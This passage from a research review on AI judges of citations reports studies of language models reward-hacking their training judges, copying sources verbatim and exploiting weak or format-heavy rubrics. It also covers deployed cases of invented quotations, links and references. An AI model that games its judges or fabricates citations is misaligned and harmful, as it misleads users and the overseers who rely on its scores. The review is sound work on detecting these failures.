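Ordinary GRPO gives every sentence in an answer the same advantage, so a copied sentence benefits from the supported sentences around it. Pham and colleagues instead score each sentence separately. A sentence earns credit only if it is not copied, adds something beyond the question, and is supported by the passages. Training then compares its score with the scores of all the other sentences written for the same question.

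In tests on four models and five sets of questions, judges that had played no part in training also found that this method improved support for the models' sentences. A judge from another model family found that, among sentences the models wrote themselves, the median share that were unsupported fell by 38%. Human annotators confirmed this fall. A second checker found 46% more supported sentences of this kind per answer. But two further judges that compared whole answers rated the trained models' answers only about as good as the original models' answers.

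The wording of a judge's instructions can also encourage copying. *DEEPRUBRIC* tells its citation judge that full support means, in part, "Statement and snippet parts are almost identical." A model could meet that description by repeating its source. Format makes up 40% of the citation score, so neatly formatted citations could earn credit without supporting anything.

*DR Tulu* identifies word-for-word copying as a way for research agents to raise their citation scores. During training, a model compares several of the agent's reports and writes new criteria that penalise such behaviour. The system also had a separate citation reward, but two branches of one training run, one with this reward and one without, gave similar results, so the improvement in its reports cannot be credited to that reward.

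### Gains that disappear under another judge

The clearest test of whether gains survive a change of judge used medical and scientific answers, not citations. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. At regular intervals, they had three leading models from different developers regrade the answers using the same criteria.

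They took the criteria that the training judge had newly credited since the previous check and calculated the share that all three other models rejected.

| Training judge | Medical answers | Science answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Stayed between 15% and 21% | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

With the weak judge, the training reward kept rising after the other models' scores had levelled off. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the model trained with the weak judge lost a quarter of its gains between steps 200 and 450. With the stronger judge, the model was still improving when training ended. A developer watching only the weak judge's scores would not have known when to stop training.

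The two training judges made similar kinds of errors, although the weak one made about seven times as many. They credited answers that met only part of a criterion, treated unstated points as stated, or accepted material that was only on topic. A judge of citations could make the same errors when a page supports only part of a claim or just discusses its subject.

A stronger judge did not make up for an incomplete rubric. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and less than 9% rewarded them for avoiding errors or other faults. After medical training with the stronger judge, the panel of three models chose the trained model's answers over the original model's on 86% of questions when using the rubric. Without the rubric, the panel chose the original model's answers on 78%. The trained model's answers were more complete but less factually correct. Mahmoud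 and colleagues caution that the panel may share blind spots with the training judges.

*DR Tulu* reports a more favourable result for a weaker judge. The agent was trained from Qwen3-8B, and in one run the original Qwen3-8B also wrote the criteria and judged the reports. The table compares this run with one that used GPT-4.1 models for both jobs. The literature-review test includes scores for citation quality.

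| | Literature-review test | Average of four tests |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 72.3 | 53.9 |
| GPT-4.1 models as judge and criteria writer | 85.8 | 59.6 |
| Qwen3-8B as judge and criteria writer | 85.3 | 58.3 |

The Qwen judge had the same original training as the agent it was judging, yet its rewards produced most of the improvement. The tests measured that improvement with their own criteria, which people had written or checked, rather than with the Qwen judge's scores. However, these results do not show how many bad citations the Qwen judge accepted.

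Information from outside the model appears to have helped somewhat. In a separate comparison, training with criteria written from search results raised the average score from 54.7 to 56.7, while criteria written from memory raised it to 55.6. With the criteria from memory, scores rose on the literature reviews but fell on the other three tests.

### Checking the reward during training

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a way to detect reward hacking during training. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge from another model family grades the same answers as the training judge. If one judge is always stricter by the same amount, the gap between their scores stays constant. A widening gap suggests that the answering model is learning to exploit the training judge.

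The method assumes that neither judge changes during the run. A shift like the one in Naboulsi's judge could create a gap even if the answering model stayed the same. The method also cannot detect errors that both judges make, so it works best alongside a sample of citations that people have checked against the sources.

*ATTRICITE* (2026) bases the reward on a known citation instead of a language model's judgment. It trains Qwen3-4B to find the paper whose citation is missing from a passage. The model searches Semantic Scholar and must choose a paper it has retrieved. It earns a reward of 1 if the paper matches the original citation and 0 otherwise, so it cannot earn a reward with an invented reference or a persuasive explanation.

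Like the main CiteGuard test, this reward counts only the original reference as correct, even when another paper supports the passage equally well. The method also needs passages whose original citations are known, so it can train a model to find sources but cannot score new claims in a research report.

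## Source checks in deployed products, courts and disputes over credit

When people rely on AI checks in their work, there is often no record of what the AI judge was given or which citations were bad, whereas researchers running experiments know both.

### A brief that several models had checked

In 2025, a California lawyer named Amir Mostafavi lost an appeal after filing an opening brief in which 21 of the 23 quotations from court decisions were invented. According to the California Court of Appeal's opinion in *Noland v. Land* (2025), he said he wrote the first drafts himself, had ChatGPT "enhance" them, and ran the results through other AI platforms to check for errors. He said he then filed the briefs without reading the enhanced versions. The court fined him $10,000.

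Lawyers have drawn different lessons from the case. Mixon (2025), in *Four AIs, 21 fabrications, one $10,000 sanction*, concludes that "AI cannot verify AI" and that the models amplified each other's fabrications. The law firm Steptoe argues that models are good at catching invented quotations if they have the text of each case and instructions to check everything against it. In its view, the models in this case failed because they had neither.

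The court's opinion does not establish either account. It does not include the prompts or the models' replies, or indicate whether the models could search the web or read the cases. The models may have flagged some of the quotations without Mostafavi noticing. They may also have added some, since he admitted that the fabrications came from relying on tools "such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, and Grok".

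It is unclear from the opinion whether Claude, Gemini or Grok checked every quotation. If all three had, and each had independently missed 20% of the invented ones, only 0.8% would have got past all three, so the draft would have needed about 2,600 invented quotations for 21 to survive. If the models did check every quotation and Mostafavi acted on their replies, they must therefore have missed far more than 20% or made largely the same errors.

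Most of the cited cases were real, so a check of case names alone would have passed most of the citations. But the brief quoted *Heckert v. MacDonald* on "frivolous litigation tactics", and the words "frivolous" and "tactics" do not appear in that decision. A simple text search would have shown that the quotation was wrong, while an AI judge without access to the decision would have needed to remember it almost word for word.

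The opposing lawyers did not alert the California Court of Appeal to the fabrications, and they too seem to have missed them until the court raised the problem. This was one reason the court did not order Mostafavi to pay them.

A single case like this shows that a brief can pass through several models and still contain mostly invented quotations. It doesn't show how often that happens, because courts never see the invented quotations that a second model catches and a lawyer removes before filing.

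Thomson Reuters has redesigned its legal assistant, CoCounsel, so that every citation links to a source the lawyer can open. Steptoe cautions that a link does not show that the source supports the sentence or is still good law. Access to the cases is not enough to make an AI judge reliable either. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, GPT-5 could look up decisions and found most of the planted errors, but more than half of its flags were wrong.

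### Invented web addresses

Commercial search systems offer much more evidence than court cases, because researchers can collect thousands of their citations. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested whether the web addresses cited by ten systems opened. They looked up dead addresses in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, and classed each one as stale if the archive had a copy and as invented if it did not.

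| System | Links tested | Dead | Invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 1,735 | 8.5% | 3.2% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4o with search | 387 | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% |

Across all ten systems, the share of invented addresses ranged from 3% to 13%. The researchers call these rates lower bounds, but the true rates could be lower, because the archive is incomplete and a real page that it never saved would count as invented. None of GPT-4o's dead links had an archived copy. This suggests that the model was making up addresses instead of copying them from search results, although the evidence is only about 34 links.

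Rao and colleagues then gave three models a small program that tests a web address and checks the archive. The models could use it while answering and replace any links that failed.

| Model | Dead links without the program | Dead links with it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% |

Each model checked its own links, so the checker and the answering model had the same training. The look-up still removed most of the dead links because its result came from outside the model. But the model also has to act on that result. GPT-5-nano, a much smaller model, kept proposing addresses the program had already rejected, and 7.5% of the links in its final answers were dead.

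The final rates may be slightly optimistic. Another breakdown in the same paper counts 1.8% of GPT-5.1's final links as probably invented. The program could not classify 10% to 20% of the three models' links, often because a website blocked it. The program also tests only whether a page exists, so a model could replace a dead link with a working one that does not support the claim.

### Working links that mislead

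In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) studied citations that link to real pages but still mislead the reader. They asked ten search-enabled models from five companies 11,200 questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums. They downloaded the cited pages and had GPT-4o-mini judge 761,495 citations.

In 30.6% of the citations, the answer misrepresented the page or made a claim that was not on it. In 27.1%, the page was an unsuitable type of source for the subject, such as a personal blog cited for a medical question. Checking only whether the page supports the claim would miss the second problem, because a blog can contain the claim it is cited for.

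The models that did well on one measure often did badly on the other.

| Model | Misrepresented the source | Used an unsuitable source |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 42.3% | 8.0% |
| Claude Haiku | 12.3% | 30.1% |

A judge would prefer Claude Haiku if it checked only whether the cited sources support the claims, and GPT-5 if it checked only the type of source. Using either judge as a training reward could leave the problem it doesn't check uncorrected. Readers cannot see the difference from the answers alone. All ten models reached the same conclusion on a question about vitamin A in fish oil, but Anthropic's models cited the US National Institutes of Health, while those from Google and Perplexity cited marketing blogs.

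These rates depend on the judge. The researchers compared its verdicts with the majority view of three people on 200 examples for each task, and kappa ranged from 0.79 to 0.88, which is close agreement. Even so, the judge's errors can distort the overall rate. If it wrongly flagged 10% of faithful citations and missed 10% of unfaithful ones, a measured misrepresentation rate of 30.6% would mean a true rate of about 26%. The judge would also count a claim as unsupported if the page had changed since the model read it.

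Seo and colleagues could download only 58% of the cited web pages. The missing pages were disproportionately from forums, which are often unsuitable sources, so the researchers expect the true failure rates to be higher than the measured ones.

Bad citations were somewhat concentrated in certain answers. Claude Sonnet misrepresented 13.1% of its sources and gave an average of 12.7 citations per answer. If the errors had been spread randomly across answers with that many citations, about 83% would have contained at least one, but 63% did. Checking a few citations in each answer could therefore help a user find the worst answers, although differences in the number of citations per answer may explain part of the gap.

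### References that passed human review

Human reviewers also miss many fabricated references. Shmatko, Adam and colleagues scanned 4,841 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025 and listed 100 fabricated references from just over 50 of them (*GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*). Each of those papers had at least three reviewers. The organizers had told reviewers to flag such references, according to Goldman (2026) in *NeurIPS, one of the world's top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers*.

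Some of the fabrications were obvious enough that a closed-book judge could have caught them. One reference listed its authors as "John Doe and Jane Smith", another as "Firstname Lastname and Others", and several gave identifiers ending in "XXXX". Others were much subtler, such as a reference that cited a real paper but left out two of its authors and added someone else. A judge would usually need the paper's record to detect that.

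These investigators work for GPTZero, which sells the tool they used and, Goldman reports, claims it is more than 99% accurate. The tool did much worse in tests by Shi and colleagues. The NeurIPS count is more credible than those tests suggest because a GPTZero employee checked every flag by hand.

The conference's board replied that a wrong reference does not necessarily invalidate a paper. An author might have described a real work to a model and asked it to format the reference. The count also does not show what share of fabrications the reviewers missed, since nobody counted the fabrications in rejected papers.

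*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives better estimates of how many hallucinated references human review catches. The researchers searched for the titles of 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. Even before ChatGPT, some titles could not be found because of formatting errors or gaps in the databases, so the researchers measured how far the share of missing titles had risen above its earlier level and attributed the increase to AI.

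An estimated 78.8% of the invented references submitted to arXiv got past its moderators. In a separate sample of biology papers, 85.3% of the invented references in the first public version remained after journal publication. These would be very high false acceptance rates for an AI judge, but the comparison is unfair to the moderators and reviewers, because arXiv does not ask its moderators to audit reference lists and journal reviewers rarely check every reference.

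In October 2025, the consulting firm KPMG published a report on AI agents. GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* found that only five of the report's 45 citations were accurate. Of the other 40, 28 had altered details and 12 were too vague, according to Moon (2026) in *A report on the benefits of AI was reportedly full of AI*. The Financial Times verified the findings.

KPMG's report also made false claims about how organizations used AI. Four of these organizations, including the Swiss bank UBS and Britain's health service, told the Financial Times that the descriptions were wrong, as Constantin (2026) reports in *KPMG pulled its AI report after UBS, the NHS, and others said*. Their statements were the independent evidence in this case. KPMG withdrew the report in June 2026, about eight months after publishing it.

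It is unclear how much AI is to blame for the KPMG errors. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563* (2026) notes that nobody has confirmed which system KPMG used or how much of the work the system did. The errors were published, but KPMG's internal checks are not on record, so it is also unclear which check failed. TechRadar's *PwC left red-faced after being caught using AI hallucinations and fake citations* describes similar problems in several reports from another large firm.

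### Whether newer models fabricate less

Judges would have fewer errors to catch if newer models fabricated fewer references, but the evidence from deployed systems is mixed. Rao and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 invented 5.4% of its links, compared with 8.8% for the search version of the older GPT-4o, though the samples were small and the confidence intervals overlapped. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, inventing 3.2% of its links compared with 3.0%.

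Seo and colleagues compared models from the same company, which probably shared a search system. Larger models were only slightly better than smaller ones, and sometimes worse. Perplexity's reasoning model misrepresented 18.0% of its sources, compared with 34.1% for the ordinary version, but chose unsuitable sources about as often. Reasoning made little difference to either problem in xAI's models. Results varied mostly between companies, which suggests a better search system may help more than a larger model. Most models in both studies date from 2025 or earlier, so the latest models may do better.

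The number of invented references in scientific papers has risen steeply. Zhao and colleagues estimate that in 2025 about 147,000 entered the four collections they studied, assuming the trend up to August continued. They found no sign that the increase was levelling off, despite the spread of models that reason and search.

That does not mean the models became less reliable, because the number of invented references in print depends on how many references models write, what share they invent, and what share authors and reviewers miss. If models invented half as large a share of references but researchers used them for four times as many, the number of invented references would still double. Better models could also make authors check less carefully.

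### What rarity does to a judge's flags

When bad citations are rare, most of an accurate judge's flags can be wrong. Suppose 2% of citations are bad, and a judge catches 95% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of the good ones. Among 1,000 citations, it flags 19 of the 20 bad ones and 49 of the 980 good ones. Only 19 of its 68 flags, about 28%, are correct.

In general, if b is the share of citations that are bad, r is the share of bad ones the judge catches, and f is its false alarm rate, then

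share of flags that are right = b × r / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

The table applies this judge to some rates measured in deployed use. The first three rates are from Zhao and colleagues and are for August 2025. SSRN hosts working papers, mainly in the social sciences, and bioRxiv hosts them for biology.

| Material | Bad citations | Flags that are right | False alarm rate at which half of flags are right |
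|---|---|---|---|
| Papers on bioRxiv | 0.21% | 4% | 0.2% |
| Papers on arXiv | 0.39% | 7% | 0.4% |
| Papers on SSRN | 1.91% | 27% | 1.9% |
| Links from Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 13.3% | 74% | 14.6% |
| Citations judged by Seo and colleagues | 30.6% | 89% | 41.9% |

Rarity is therefore mainly a problem when a judge checks whether the sources cited in published papers exist. If a judge with the same error rates checked whether search systems represent their sources correctly, most of its flags would be right. However, that check is harder, so a judge is less likely to achieve these error rates on it.

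Papers contain many references, which makes false alarms worse for authors. The papers studied by Zhao and colleagues average about 44. If a judge wrongly flagged 5% of good references at random, it would flag at least one reference in about 90% of papers with 44 good references.

The ACL, the main association for computational linguistics, has rejected papers with hallucinated references and requires their authors to resubmit through the normal process. NeurIPS treats a hallucinated reference as grounds for rejection. If a conference acted on this judge's flags without having a person confirm them, most of the authors it punished would be innocent.

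A second judge can help if it makes different mistakes. In the example with 68 flags, an independent judge with the same error rates would confirm about 18 of the 19 correct flags and only 2 or 3 of the 49 false alarms. About 88% of the flags that both judges raised would be right. But if the second judge repeated half of the false alarms, only about 42% would be right. This could easily happen when both judges search the same database and miss the same obscure works.

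### A dispute over the origin of an AI result

In September 2026, a dispute arose over provenance on a much larger scale when two mathematicians said that an AI company's result might have drawn on their work.

On September 8, OpenAI announced that its AI had solved a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had been working on related ideas, partly with OpenAI's coding tool, Codex. They say this work may have influenced the result without receiving credit, as Voss (2026) reports in *AI Ethics Row Over OpenAI's Navier-Stokes Proof*.

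Mills (2026) reports in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* that OpenAI denies any connection with other research. Three days after the announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published an open letter criticizing AI companies for putting speed ahead of verification and attribution.

Checking OpenAI's proof shows only whether it is correct. Comparing the result with the earlier work would not settle its origin, because a close match could mean that the company used that work or that two groups independently found the same natural approach. An AI judge comparing the two texts would face the same difficulty, however capable it was.

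OpenAI's AI could have arrived at the ideas in the proof in several ways, and each would leave a different record.

| Possible route | Record that could confirm it or make it unlikely |
|---|---|
| The model learned from users' conversations | The training data, with dates, and a search of it for the disputed ideas |
| Staff read the conversations | Access logs for the stored conversations |
| Staff heard of the idea and directed the AI towards it | The AI's full instructions and staff messages from before the run |
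| The AI found it independently | A complete log of the run, showing where the idea first appeared |

The researchers would need to provide dated drafts and their own conversations with the models, so that an investigator would know what to look for. OpenAI holds most of the other records. Since it has an interest in the outcome, an outside investigator would need to get those records directly, under an agreement protecting users' privacy and the company's secrets.

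Even complete logs could show only that nobody opened the researchers' conversations, not that nobody had mentioned the idea to an employee in person. OpenAI could also repeat the run with a model and instructions that predate any possible contact. If the AI reached the same result, that would show independent discovery was possible, but not that it happened the first time.
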